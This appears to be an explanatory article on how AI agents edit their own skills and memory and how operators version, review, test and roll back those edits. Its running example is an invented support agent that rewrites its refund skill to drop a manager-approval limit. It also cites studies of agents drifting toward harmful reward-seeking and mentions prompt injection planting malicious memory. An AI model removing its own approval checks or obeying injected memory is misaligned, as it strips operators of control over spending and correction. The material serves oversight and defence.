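# Reviewing, versioning and rolling back the changes AI agents make to themselves

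## What agents change about themselves, and why it needs control

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out multi-step tasks. The model takes in text and produces text. The program around it turns some of that output into actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and passes the results back to the model, which then produces the next step. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop of observation, reasoning and action.

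Many agents now write text for their own later use. An agent may store the procedure that finally worked on a difficult task, or a correction from its user. The agent reads this text in later runs and acts on it. A *self-edit* is any lasting change an agent makes to its own skills, memory, prompts or settings. Self-edits help operators, the people or companies that run agents, because nobody has to explain the same procedure twice. But operators also need some control over self-edits, because an agent can store a wrong lesson as easily as a right one and keep applying it.

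### The text that steers an agent

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. Whatever it needs for a task must be in its *context window*, the text it reads before producing output. The context window begins with the *system prompt*, standing instructions that the program calling the model places before the conversation.

Hermes Agent, an agent program from the AI company Nous Research, builds its system prompt out of files. A worked example in Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly* opens with an identity file that sets the agent's character and tone. The assembled prompt also contains guidance on tools, notes the agent has saved (the user's preferred editor, a time zone), a profile of the user, a list of skills and the rules of the software project at hand. People write some of these files and the agent writes others, as Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* sets out:

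| Stored text | What it holds | Who writes it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Identity, tone, style | A person | Start of each session |
| AGENTS.md | Project conventions and commands | A person | Start of each session |
| MEMORY.md | Notes on the environment, tools and lessons learned | The agent | Start of each session |
| USER.md | The user's name, role and preferences | The agent | Start of each session |
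| SKILL.md files | Procedures for particular kinds of task | People and the agent | Description always, body when a task calls for it |

*Memory* means the stored notes that an agent reads in later sessions. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* gives a limit of only 2,200 characters for the main notes file in Hermes, or about 800 tokens (pieces of text that are on average somewhat shorter than a word). Hermes copies the file into the system prompt only when a session starts, so a note saved mid-session doesn't enter the prompt until the next session. A wrong note can therefore look harmless at first.

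Settings, by contrast, are values that the surrounding program applies regardless of what the model produces, such as which tools exist or which commands need a person's approval. *System prompt*, part of the documentation for OpenClaw, another agent program, describes the prompt's safety instructions as advisory and directs operators to tool policies and approvals for hard enforcement. Agents can edit settings too. An OpenClaw agent can change its own configuration through a tool reserved for the owner, but the tool blocks changes to the security and approval settings for running commands.

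### How a skill file works

A *skill* is a stored procedure, usually a text file with optional scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Zhou and colleagues divide it into a main instruction document, supporting resources and the conditions under which the skill applies. The most common format comes from the AI company Anthropic, which published it as an open standard in December 2025. In this format, a skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which starts with a name and description, followed by the instructions.

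Here is a skill for a customer support agent. The skill, the agent and the company that runs it are all invented.

```
---
name: refunds
description: Handle refund requests. Use when a customer
  asks for money back.
---
# Refunds
1. Look up the order and confirm the payment.
2. Check the customer's reason against the returns policy.
3. Ask a manager before refunding more than $100.
4. Issue the refund and send a confirmation.
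```

The model loads a skill in stages, which the standard's website, Agent Skills, lists as discovery, activation and execution. At startup, the program puts only the name and description of each skill into the context window. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for their money back, the model matches the request to the description and issues a command to open SKILL.md. The four steps enter the context window only after that command. If the body mentions other files, the model opens them as needed.

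This arrangement is meant to save tokens. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, a description takes about 100 tokens and a body takes under 5,000. An agent with fifty skills therefore carries around 5,000 tokens of descriptions into every conversation, whereas loading every body could take up to 250,000.

Edits to different parts of a skill do different kinds of damage. Changing the body alters how the agent does a job, while changing the description alters which jobs it uses the skill for. If a refund skill's description were changed to "Use for any customer complaint", the refund steps would start to load in conversations where the customer hadn't asked for a refund, even if the body hadn't changed. A skill can also include scripts, which the agent runs and the model sees only the output of. Someone who reads SKILL.md but skips the scripts has not seen everything the skill does.

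### Three moments of self-editing

Anthropic introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, and hoped that agents would one day create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Hermes and OpenClaw agents now routinely create and edit skills, at three moments.

Some agents change their own skills during a task. Hermes gives its agent a tool for creating, patching and deleting skills. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent uses it after working out a procedure worth repeating, finding a way past errors, or being corrected by the user. When OpenClaw's agent follows a learned skill that turns out to be wrong, it patches the skill before the turn ends.

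OpenClaw's *Self-learning* describes a background review that runs after the conversation has gone quiet. Once a session has made ten model calls since its last review, OpenClaw queues another, which normally starts after 30 seconds without activity. The review runs on a copy of the conversation with one extra instruction at the end. Only the skill-editing tool works in that copy, so the review cannot accidentally repeat the user's task. It makes at most one change and usually makes none. Hermes runs a similar review about every ten turns, which can rewrite even skills that a person wrote by hand.

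Periodic maintenance covers the whole collection of skills and isn't tied to a particular conversation. OpenClaw shortens one oversized learned skill a day and archives those that have gone unused for 30 days. Nous Research's *Curator* describes a Hermes component that, by default, runs once seven days have passed and the agent has been idle for two hours. It marks skills as stale after 14 days without use and archives them after 30. It can also have a model merge overlapping skills, but this is off by default. Warp, which makes tools for programmers, uses scheduled runs to improve skills as well as tidy them. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* explains that a separate agent reads people's feedback on earlier runs and proposes a small edit to the underlying skill. The edit can go through the same review as any change to the company's code, and once someone merges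 it, the next run uses it.

In Warp's arrangement, a person must approve an edit before it is used. By default, OpenClaw and Hermes let self-edits take effect without approval, but operators can set OpenClaw's Skill Workshop to hold drafts for review, and Hermes has a similar setting.

Both projects try to steer what goes into a skill. OpenClaw's review is meant to keep out details that applied to only one request. Nous Research wants lessons rather than logs, with no dates, quoted chat or account of the incident, so that each rule makes sense on its own. That keeps files short and readable, but it also makes a rule drawn from a single afternoon look as well supported as one drawn from fifty cases.

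### One rewritten line

The invented support agent runs its refund skill 40 times a day. One run in ten is for a refund above $100, and these larger refunds average $150. One day a manager approves three of them in a single conversation. The agent then changes the third step of its skill from "Ask a manager before refunding more than $100" to "Refunds over $100 are approved; issue them directly."

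The agent had some reason for this. It asked three times, the manager said yes each time, and each question made the customer wait. But the manager only approved three refunds and did not change the policy. The limit also existed only in that sentence of the skill. The company's payment tool accepts any amount, so once the sentence is gone, nothing else limits the agent's refunds.

OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* points out that a person can ignore one bad answer, while a bad skill can become part of how future work gets done. In the refund case, one refund wrongly issued without a manager costs the company $150 on average. The rewritten skill issues four unchecked refunds a day, which comes to 120 refunds and $18,000 over 30 days. Much of this money may be owed anyway, since managers would have approved many of the requests. The company loses whatever they would have refused, and it no longer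 has a way of knowing how much that is. The edit does not affect the other 36 runs each day, so someone who spot-checks a single conversation has a nine in ten chance of picking one of those.

### Why behaviour changes while the model stays the same

Nothing in this story changed the model's *weights*, the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model turns input into output. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the knowledge a model absorbs into its weights during training from the knowledge an agent obtains while it runs, by opening documents, calling tools or loading skills. When an agent edits its own stored text, it changes only the second kind of knowledge.

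A model with weights θ assigns a probability P<sub>θ</sub>(y | c) to each possible output y, where c is everything in the context window. A self-edit changes c to c′ and leaves θ unchanged. For a $150 refund, the likely next step is "ask a manager" with the old line in the context window and "issue the refund" with the new one. Because the model version identifies only θ, an operator who confirms that it has not changed still can't tell whether c has.

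*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how large the effect can be. It tested seven leading models of the time on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case paired a new request with a short history of past actions and the feedback those actions had earned. With the histories in the context window, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded in more than 60% of cases with actions that had scored well before but harmed the user or the business. Without the histories, the rate was zero for every model, so the stored text accounts for the whole effect. The researchers wrote the histories by hand to encourage such choices, so the 60% figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary service.

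A second experiment by Shao and colleagues resembles the refund example. They simulated 100 rounds of conversation between customers and a service agent that stored its experiences, and tested the agent on the same ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour held steady for most of the first 60 rounds and then collapsed. According to the logs, this happened because the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating for it, and from then on treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. Ten requests is a small test, and the model, Qwen2.5-72B, is well behind current ones, which may be less prone to generalize from a single high rating. But current models' output still depends on the context window in the same way. Shao and colleagues also tried telling models to treat stored experiences as reference only, which lowered the average rate of harmful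 choices across the test cases only from 71.8% to 51.4%.

### Terms borrowed from software

Programmers have long had to manage text files that change often and break things when they change badly, and their working vocabulary carries over to skills and memory. A *diff* is a line-by-line display of what someone added and removed between two versions. For the refund skill it is two lines long:

```
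- 3. Ask a manager before refunding more than $100.
+ 3. Refunds over $100 are approved; issue them directly.
```

A *commit* is a saved version of a set of files, with a record of who saved it and when, and usually a short message about why. Git, the version control program that most software teams use, stores a project's history as a chain of commits.

A *content hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes whenever the file does, even by one character. It shows that a file has changed, but not whether the change was good. Hermes Agent records the hash of each skill that a user installs from a public library. If the file's current hash no longer matches, the skill has been edited, and the updater skips it to avoid overwriting the edit. Hermes also uses hashes in its change ledger, a log of skill edits.

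For that, operators need a *regression suite*, a fixed set of test tasks they run after a change to check that it has not broken what worked before. A small suite for the refund skill might contain requests for $40, exactly $100 and $150, and require the agent to ask a manager about the last one. The original skill passes all three tests, but the rewritten one fails on the $150 request.

A *rollback* restores stored text or settings to an earlier version. Rolling back the refund skill restores its old third step, so the next run that loads the file will again ask a manager before paying out $150. This works only if someone kept the old file, and it doesn't reverse refunds the agent has already paid. Before Hermes rolls back its skills, it saves their current state so that an operator who picked the wrong version can undo the rollback.

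## Keeping every version of an agent's skills and memory

An agent that simply overwrites SKILL.md leaves no old copy to restore. Operators can keep old copies in two main ways, by putting the agent's skills and memory in a Git repository, where each edit becomes a commit, or by using a storage service that saves a new version at every write.

### Skills and memory in a Git repository

A *repository* is a folder of files together with their saved history. Letta, a company that makes agents with long-term memory, gives each agent its own repository, which it calls a context repository or MemFS. According to Letta's *MemFS*, the repository contains the agent's notes and skills as text files. For agents that run in Letta's cloud, the company's servers hold the main copy, and the agent works on a second copy on whatever computer it is using.

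If the invented support agent ran on Letta's system, its refund edit would go through these steps:

1. The agent opens `skills/refunds/SKILL.md` in its local copy and rewrites the third step.
2. It commits the change, and Git computes an ID for the commit by hashing the files, the message and a link to the previous commit.
3. The commit goes to Letta's servers (a *push*). Until then, the edit exists on one computer only.
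4. Other computers that run the agent fetch the commit (a *pull*), and the next run that loads the skill reads the new third step.

The old file stays in the history. Agents that run only on a user's own machine have no server copy, so the user has to back up the repository.

Each commit's ID depends on the commit before it, so altering an old version changes the ID of every later one. This protects the record but makes it harder to remove an old version permanently.

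*Git Context Controller* (2025), an earlier proposal, gave agents commands modelled on Git's and left them to commit when they reached a milestone, such as finishing a function. This can leave smaller changes, such as a one-line edit to a refund limit, without their own commits. Letta's system commits every memory edit.

### Separate copies for background agents

Letta also runs background agents that review recent conversations or reorganise the memory, and they may need to write at the same time as the main agent. Each background agent gets a *worktree*, a second working folder attached to the same repository, where it can edit and commit on a *branch*, a separate line of commits, without touching the files the main agent is using. Letta introduced the design partly for speed. When a new agent learns from a user's old coding sessions, several background agents each take some of the sessions,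 work in parallel and then merge their results.

To merge two branches, Git finds the last commit they share and compares each branch with it. Where only one branch has changed a passage, Git takes that change. Where both have changed the same lines in different ways, Git stops and writes both versions into the file. Suppose the support agent has declared refunds over $100 approved, while a background agent has gone over the same week's conversations and raised the limit to $150:

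```
<<<<<<< HEAD
3. Refunds over $100 are approved; issue them directly.
=======
3. Ask a manager before refunding more than $150.
>>>>>>> background-review
```

To resolve a Git conflict, someone has to choose a version, delete the marker lines and commit the result. In Letta's system, an agent tries this first. Tessl's *Managing Shared Memory*, a published copy of a skill that comes with Letta's agents, covers repositories that several agents share. If another agent has pushed first, the program around the agent fetches the newer commits, reapplies the agent's commits on top of them and tries to push once more. If that produces a conflict, the program leaves the files alone and adds a reminder to the agent's next turn. Letta's *Changelog* lists a later addition, a background worker that repairs Git conflicts after a turn ends.

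According to Nous Research's *Agent Merge-Conflict Arbiter*, an agent that resolves a conflict with another agent's work tends either to overwrite the other's change or to abandon its own. The company's remedy is to give a third agent both diffs and an account of what each side intended. In the refund conflict, a support agent that favoured its own change would remove the limit, perhaps without anyone reading the merge.

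Guo (2026) argues in *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* that coding agents' memory should be kept in the software project's own repository, where the team's existing safeguards, including review before a merge, also apply to it. Letta's background agents, however, merge their work automatically. Git still records the history and diffs, but nobody reviews the changes before they are merged, so a bad edit can get through.

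### A service that saves every write

Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, keeps memory in *memory stores*. A store is a collection of text documents, each with a path such as `/refunds.md`. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the operator can attach up to eight stores when a session starts, and each appears to the agent as a folder. The agent edits the files with its ordinary tools, and the service saves every change as a *memory version*. Nobody can modify a version except to redact it.

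The agent doesn't have to remember to commit or push its changes. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* distinguishes versions that record a creation, a modification or a deletion, and an update that doesn't change the text adds no version.

Each version in the memory store covers a single document, though. If the agent changed its refund procedure and a related note together, the store would hold two versions, linked only by session and time. Git could hold both edits in one commit, which would let an operator undo them together.

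### When two writers change the same text

In a memory store, all writers edit the same live text. Suppose that at 10:00 the support agent reads `/refunds.md` to add a tip about broken kettles. At 10:01 a manager lowers the approval limit in the file from $100 to $80. At 10:02 the agent saves its copy, which has the new tip but the old $100 limit. This overwrites the manager's change without warning anyone, though the change is still in the version history.

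A content hash can prevent this. When a program reads a document from the store, it also receives the document's 64-character SHA-256 hash. The program can send this hash back with the new text as a *precondition* for the update. The server compares it with the hash of the text it currently holds. After the manager's edit the two hashes differ, so the server rejects the update with an error, and the program has to read the document again and add the kettle tip to the $80 version. Anthropic offers the same check for deletions.

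But the check is optional. According to Anthropic's *Update a Memory*, an update without a precondition goes through unconditionally. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that several agents can work on one store at the same time without overwriting each other, but the company's guide explains the hash check only for requests that a program sends to the service, not for files that an agent saves in its folder. An operator who wants several agents to write to one store should test what happens when two of them save the same file at once.

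Git users can also use this check. Letta's *Manage shared memory* describes the same precondition for programs that edit a shared repository through Letta's software development kit rather than Git.

### How the two designs compare

| | Git repository (Letta) | Memory store (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of history | A commit, which can cover many files | A version of one document |
| Branching | Branches and worktrees, with merging | No branches; a trial copy needs its own store |
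| Access control | By repository, with extra checks for protected files | Read-only or read-write, for each store in each session |
| Life of old versions | As long as the repository | At least 30 days |
| Removing personal data | Rewrite the history and replace every copy | Redact each version that contains it |
| What a person can read | Files, commit messages and diffs | Files and the full text of each version |

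Branches let an operator try an edit on one copy while the live agent keeps using another. Anthropic's periodic memory clean-up, called dreaming, works similarly by writing its result to a new store.

Access control is simpler in a memory store. If the operator attaches a store as read-only, the file system rejects every write. But stores are writable by default, and Anthropic warns operators about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page. These instructions could make the agent save malicious text that it would treat as trusted memory in later sessions. The support company could put its refund policy in a read-only store and give the agent a separate writable store for its own notes. The agent could then no longer change the $100 limit, but it could still write a note saying that managers always approve refunds, and it would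 read both the policy and the note in later runs.

Git by itself doesn't protect individual files, so anyone who can push to a repository can usually change anything in it. Letta's *syncing-memory-filesystem*, a skill from an earlier version of the system, says that the agent can't edit a file whose header contains `read_only: true` and can't change that header field either. A check on the agent's computer rejects any commit that breaks this rule. Letta's server also rejects such changes, which matters because an agent with full use of Git could skip the local check.

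Git makes the history easier for people to read. Letta's *Memory & dreaming* describes a web page where users can browse the agent's files, commits and diffs. Anthropic's service returns the full text of any stored version, but an operator who wants a diff has to compare two versions with another program.

Operators who want both designs can use `ant apply`, a command Anthropic released in September 2026. It creates and updates skills and memory stores from files in a repository, once the operator has approved a plan of the changes. Operators can review the starting text in Git and then let agents write to the store, but they still have to decide what happens to the agents' own notes the next time someone runs the command.

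### Keeping old versions and getting rid of them

Anthropic keeps memory versions for 30 days. It also keeps recent versions of a document regardless of age, so a document that rarely changes may have a much longer history. An operator can restore an old version by writing its text back, but only while the service still has that text.

Under this rule, the files that agents edit most are the most likely to lose their old versions. Suppose the support agent removes the manager approval step from its refund notes on 1 March, then edits the notes every day. By the middle of April, the last version with the approval step is more than 30 days old, has over 40 newer versions, and may be gone. If the agent had left the file alone after 1 March, the service would probably still have the good version. Anthropic advises operators who need a longer history to export it.

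Letta's repositories keep their history without a time limit. Only the latest files count toward the storage allowance (5 MiB per repository on the free plan and 50 MiB on the next plan up), so a long history doesn't use it up.

Services also handle deletion differently. In Anthropic's service, a document's versions survive when someone deletes the document, but according to Anthropic's *Memory Stores*, deleting a whole store removes its versions too. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes a similar service, Memory Bank, where a deleted memory's revisions stay available for only 48 hours. Letta's software kit has no way to restore a deleted repository.

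Sometimes the operator needs to erase old text. Suppose the support agent saved a customer's home address in its notes, edited the notes 12 more times, and the customer asks the company to delete the address. In a memory store, the operator first saves a new version without the address, because the current version can't be redacted. The operator then redacts the 13 older versions that contain it. Redaction erases a version's text, path, size and hash, but keeps the record of who made the change and when. The company has to clean up any copies it exported earlier separately.

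Deleting the address in a new Git commit leaves it in the earlier commits. To remove it, the operator has to rewrite the history starting from the commit that added it, which gives that commit and every later one a new ID. Any log that refers to the old IDs then points to commits that no longer exist in the repository. The operator also has to replace every other copy, including worktrees and backups, since an agent that merges from an old copy could bring the address back. For an agent whose notes are mostly about customers, this is a good reason to prefer a memory store, or at least to keep customer notes out of the repository that holds the skills.

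### What Git does to an agent's performance

*GitOfThoughts* (Shekar, Abhishek H S and Krishnan, 2026) found no clear evidence that keeping memory in Git makes an agent worse at finding what it needs. It compared Git with other kinds of storage, including a plain text file and a *vector database*, which stores each text with a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds texts whose numbers are similar. On 500 mathematics problems, a model without any memory solved 66.6%. With worked examples from other problems, it solved 65.8% using Git, 66.8% using the text file and 68.2% using the vector database. All of these differences were small enough to be chance.

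In an early test on 40 science questions, Git scored 15 percentage points higher than no memory. The lead shrank to one point when the researchers repeated the test with 98 questions.

Memory did raise accuracy when a stored problem was almost identical to the new one, by 12 to 13.5 points for the smaller of two models and by 22.5 to 28.5 points for the larger. Neither model benefited when the stored problem used the same method with different numbers, and the researchers concluded that the models were finding answers rather than learning methods. Both models were far smaller than today's best, which may get more out of a worked example.

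Git was also fast enough, taking about 15 milliseconds to save a lesson and about 48 to search for one, whereas a call to a model typically takes seconds. Shekar and colleagues conclude that the reasons to use Git are its history, diffs and ability to merge, since it neither improves nor harms accuracy.

### What a diff shows well and badly

Here is the refund edit as Git displays it, with the unchanged lines around it:

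```
--- a/skills/refunds/SKILL.md
+++ b/skills/refunds/SKILL.md
@@ -6,5 +6,5 @@
 # Refunds
 1. Look up the order and confirm the payment.
 2. Check the customer's reason against the returns policy.
-3. Ask a manager before refunding more than $100.
+3. Refunds over $100 are approved; issue them directly.
 4. Issue the refund and send a confirmation.
```

The line with the @ signs shows that the diff covers five lines, starting at line 6, in both the old file and the new one. A manager who has never used Git could understand this edit because it is small and each step has its own line. Git compares whole lines by default, so if all four steps were written as one paragraph on a single line, the diff would show the whole paragraph twice and the reader would have to find the difference. Git's option to compare word by word helps with this.

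It doesn't help much when an agent rewrites everything. Suppose the agent decides that its refund steps would read better as prose:

```
-1. Look up the order and confirm the payment.
-2. Check the customer's reason against the returns policy.
-3. Ask a manager before refunding more than $100.
-4. Issue the refund and send a confirmation.
+Find the order and make sure the customer paid for it.
+If the returns policy covers the reason, issue the refund
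+and send a confirmation.
```

This edit also removes the manager's approval, but none of the added lines mentions managers or limits. The new text makes sense on its own, so to catch the problem, a reader has to look for each old rule in the new text. That takes a while in a 200-line skill, and language models can reword 200 lines as easily as they can change one.

Moved text is easy to misread in a diff. If the agent put the manager step after the payment step, the diff would show the same sentence deleted in one place and added in another. A reader could take this for tidying, but the agent would ask for permission after it had paid.

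Periodic maintenance produces the diffs that are hardest to review. Letta's clean-up skill backs up the memory, then splits large files, merges duplicates and reorganises it into 15 to 25 files. If an agent merges three 40-line skills into one of 70 lines, the diff can show 120 lines removed and 70 added. At least 50 lines are gone. Some were duplicates, but one may have been the only mention of a spending limit, and the diff doesn't distinguish between them.

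A skill's scripts can change while SKILL.md stays the same. The refund skill might have a script that checks the amount against a limit, and an agent could change that limit from 100 to 1000. Git shows this change if the script is in the repository, but a manager who can judge a refund policy may not be able to judge code. For compiled programs, Git by default shows only that the file has changed. If a script downloads instructions from a website each time it runs, those instructions can change without appearing in a diff.

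A person may be unable to review changes to notes stored in a vector database. The text-to-numbers model that Shekar and colleagues used turns each text into 384 numbers, and a person can't interpret a diff between two such lists. Many vector databases keep the original text next to the numbers, so an operator can at least compare the text. But the numbers determine which notes the agent finds, so after a switch to another text-to-numbers model, the agent may find different notes even if nobody has edited one. It is sensible to keep the text under version control and rebuild the numbers from it when needed. Letta's agents search their files without a vector index by default, but one can be added.

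### Merges that keep both sides of a contradiction

Git reports a conflict when two branches change the same or neighbouring lines, but it doesn't compare meanings. Suppose the support agent changes its refund skill to "Refunds over $100 are approved; issue them directly", while a background agent adds "A manager must approve every refund over $100" to a file of notes about the managers. The two changes are in different files, so Git merges them without a conflict. The next run may then read both sentences, and depending on which one the model follows, the agent could ask a manager about a $150 refund in one conversation and pay it immediately in the next.

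Shekar and colleagues tested how the arrangement of files affects whether merging two memories exposes contradictions. They had two processes save lessons on separate branches, then added five pairs of lessons written to contradict each other. When each topic had its own file, all five contradictions produced a merge conflict. The researchers also tried joining the two memories into one text, which kept all five contradictions and produced no error.

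Git also missed contradictions when each file's name came from a hash of its contents, because two contradictory lessons then had different names and Git treated them as unrelated new files. The lessons were simple placeholders, so the test shows how Git behaves but not how often real agents contradict each other.

An operator can therefore make Git more useful by requiring one file per topic, with fixed names. The same rule helps with a memory store, since the service won't create a second document at a path already in use. But fixed names only help when both agents choose the same topic. A rule about large refunds for regular customers could reasonably go under refunds or under regular customers, and if two agents choose differently, Git will merge their contradictory rules without a conflict. Anthropic's hash check would also accept both, because only one agent has changed each document.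 To find out how the agent handles the combined text, the operator has to run the agent on a $150 refund, preferably more than once.

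## Releasing prompts, skills and settings as one tested set

Suppose the support company runs its agent on a $150 refund request 60 times, and the agent asks a manager every time. That result applies to the combination of prompt, model, skills and settings the agent used that day. If the company later rewrites the system prompt or switches models, the refund skill keeps the same version number and content hash, but the 60 passes no longer show what the agent will do.

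### What else decides a refund

The refund skill has no effect unless the model loads it, and that depends partly on the other skills. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* warns that a new skill with too broad a description can take requests away from existing ones. If a colleague adds a complaints skill with the description "Use whenever a customer is unhappy", the agent may use that skill for the customer with the broken kettle, and its steps may not mention managers. The agent may also load the right skill but fail to carry out the third step because someone has renamed the tool for contacting a manager. Anthropic also recommends testing each skill on every model a company uses, because the same skill works better on some models than on others.

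Sampling settings can change the agent's behaviour without any change to its prompts or skills. The program running the model picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, after adjusting them using a setting called *temperature*. At temperature T, a token with probability p<sub>i</sub> gets a new probability of p<sub>i</sub><sup>1/T</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub><sup>1/T</sup>.

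Suppose that at a temperature of 1, "ask a manager" has a probability of 0.9 and "issue the refund" has 0.1, so the odds are 9 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, to 81 to 1, while a temperature of 2 takes their square root, 3 to 1. If the agent handles 120 large refunds in 30 days, it would skip the manager about 12 times at a temperature of 1, once or twice at 0.5, and 30 times at 2. A real agent makes this decision over many tokens, so these numbers are only illustrative.

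### A manifest for the refund agent

A *release set* is the exact versions of model, prompts, skills, tools and settings that a team tested and runs together. The team can list them in a file called a *manifest*. Here is one for the refund agent, with invented names and numbers:

```
release: support-agent-41
model: example-model-2026-09-14
system_prompt: support-main, version 12
skills:
  refunds: version 7      # sha256 3f9a...
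  complaints: version 5   # sha256 b20c...
tools:
  ask_manager: version 2
  issue_refund: version 4
settings:
  temperature: 0.5
  max_output_tokens: 1500
memory_at_test: copy of 2026-11-19
tests:
  suite: refund-requests, version 9
  result: 60 of 60 passed
  date: 2026-11-20
```

Changing any line above `tests` creates release 42, which has no test result until the team runs the suite again. The hashes show whether someone has edited a skill without changing its version number, and Anthropic advises checking them at deployment. Memory is harder to keep unchanged because the agent continues to write notes after the release, so the manifest can only identify the notes the agent had during the test. An operator who wants the whole set to stay as tested has to make the notes read-only.

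Settings need versions as much as instructions do. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents on a schedule or in response to events in a repository, keeps both in one file, with settings such as permissions and tools at the top and instructions below. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) collected 1,248 of these files for *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*. Of the 8,575 changes they analysed, 44.8% affected only the settings, 37.8% only the instructions and 17.3% both. A team that versioned only its instructions would have no record of nearly half of these changes. Khelifi and colleagues also found that 108 of 365 projects used at least one file from somebody else's repository, so part of their release set could change when another team edited that file.

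*AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, treats changing the model and the prompt together as the riskiest kind of change and recommends testing each change separately before combining them. The support company would test the new model with the old prompt, the old model with the new prompt, and then both together. If only the last test fails, each change works alone and the problem is in how they interact.

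### Registries, labels and flags

Many teams keep their prompts in a *prompt registry*, a service that stores each prompt under a name and gives every saved text a new version number. Saved versions can't be changed, so version 12 of `support-main` always has the same text. A *label* such as "production" points to one version, and people can move it to another. Suppose the label points to version 12. When a conversation starts, the agent's program fetches that version from the registry. Once someone moves the label to version 13, the next conversation uses the new text without a code release.

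This lets a person who knows the refund policy correct a sentence without waiting for a programmer, and undo the correction by moving the label back. But the prompt can end up not matching the code. If version 13 mentions a tool for partial refunds that the programmers don't release until Thursday, the agent has instructions it can't yet follow.

Separate labels also produce combinations that nobody has tested. Suppose one person moves the prompt's label on Monday and another moves the refund skill's label on Tuesday. Each tested their change with the old version of the other part, but from Tuesday the agent runs both new versions. The company can avoid this by labelling the manifest instead. "Production" then points to release 41, and moving it to release 42 switches every part at once. Conversations under way should stay on the release they started with, so the refund rules don't change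 halfway through a refund.

A *feature flag* is a switch that a running program reads to choose between two behaviours. Teams use flags to release code before turning it on, or to turn it on for only some customers. Five independent on-off flags allow 32 combinations, more than most teams would test, while a single flag that chooses between release 41 and release 42 allows two.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI number skill versions

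Anthropic and OpenAI both let developers upload skills to their servers and refer to them in requests. Anthropic gives each uploaded version its own ID, and Anthropic's *Versions* explains that developers can pin a skill to a version by putting its ID in the reference. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Versions* used timestamps such as 1759178010641129 as IDs. OpenAI uses short version numbers such as "2", and according to OpenAI's *Versions*, nobody can alter a version after uploading it.

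When a request leaves out the version, Anthropic's system uses the latest version, which Anthropic's *Skills* defines as the newest one. OpenAI's system uses the skill's default version. OpenAI's *Skills* describes this as a pointer that developers move themselves, so it works much like a "production" label.

Suppose the support agent can upload skills, and its requests don't specify a version. It removes the manager's approval from the third step and uploads the result as version 8. With Anthropic, the next request uses version 8. Anthropic tells companies to pin skills to a version in production, because an upload by anyone in the workspace immediately changes what unpinned agents run. With OpenAI, the agent stays on version 7 until someone makes version 8 the default. But an uploader can make a version the default while uploading it, so an agent with upload rights could still put its own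 edit into use.

These version references don't work everywhere. OpenAI's apply to skills in its hosted environment. When a developer runs skills locally or through OpenAI's Agents API, the agent reads them from ordinary folders and uses whatever version is there. Skills uploaded to Anthropic's API don't carry over to its chat website or coding tool, so a company that uses all three has to update the skills in each. Anthropic recommends keeping the master copy in Git.

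Pinning a skill's version also leaves the model's version unpinned. OpenAI's example specifies version 2 of a skill but names the model only as `gpt-6-astra`, without a date.

### When the model changes under the same name

Providers often offer a model under both a dated name and an *alias*, an undated name that they can later point to a newer version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of poor practices in programs that use language models, lists relying on an alias alone. Its example replaces `gpt-4o` with `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`.

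Suppose the manifest for release 41 had used the alias `example-model`. The agent passes its tests on 20 November, and on 1 December the provider points the alias to a new version. Every version number and hash in the manifest still matches, and it still shows 60 passes out of 60. But the system prompt also includes an instruction not to keep customers waiting, and the new model gives that line more weight. As a result, the agent now pays one in ten large refunds without asking, which comes to 12 refunds and $1,800 over 30 days.

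*AI Assurance* recommends running regression tests continuously because software that watches only for errors and slow responses won't detect a change like this. If the company sent the agent 20 requests for $150 every night, it would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) of seeing at least one failure on the first night.

Models have changed while their names stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same alias (a name that can be moved to a different version). They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that all nine model providers it examined offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a list of which version each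 alias currently stood for.

Dated model names are safer, but customers have to take them on trust. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. They also note that setting the temperature to 0 reduces random variation within one version but doesn't stop the provider from replacing it.

Two reports describe behaviour changing when it should have stayed the same, but neither is conclusive. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` in which the effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that they had used the same procedure and model name, and concluded that OpenAI had updated the model without announcing it. But a fault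 in the test program could also produce eight exact zeros.

In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next. The difference could easily be due to chance. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou repeated the same questions to versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the answers changed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, respectively. An operator should therefore run an unchanged release several times to learn how much its results normally vary before blaming the provider.

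### How prompts and instruction files change in practice

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), an early study, examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 software repositories, up to August 2024. Only 204 of 931 commit messages (21.9%) mentioned the prompt change, and 142 of those were as vague as "Update prompts". The other 62, about 7% of the total, gave some detail.

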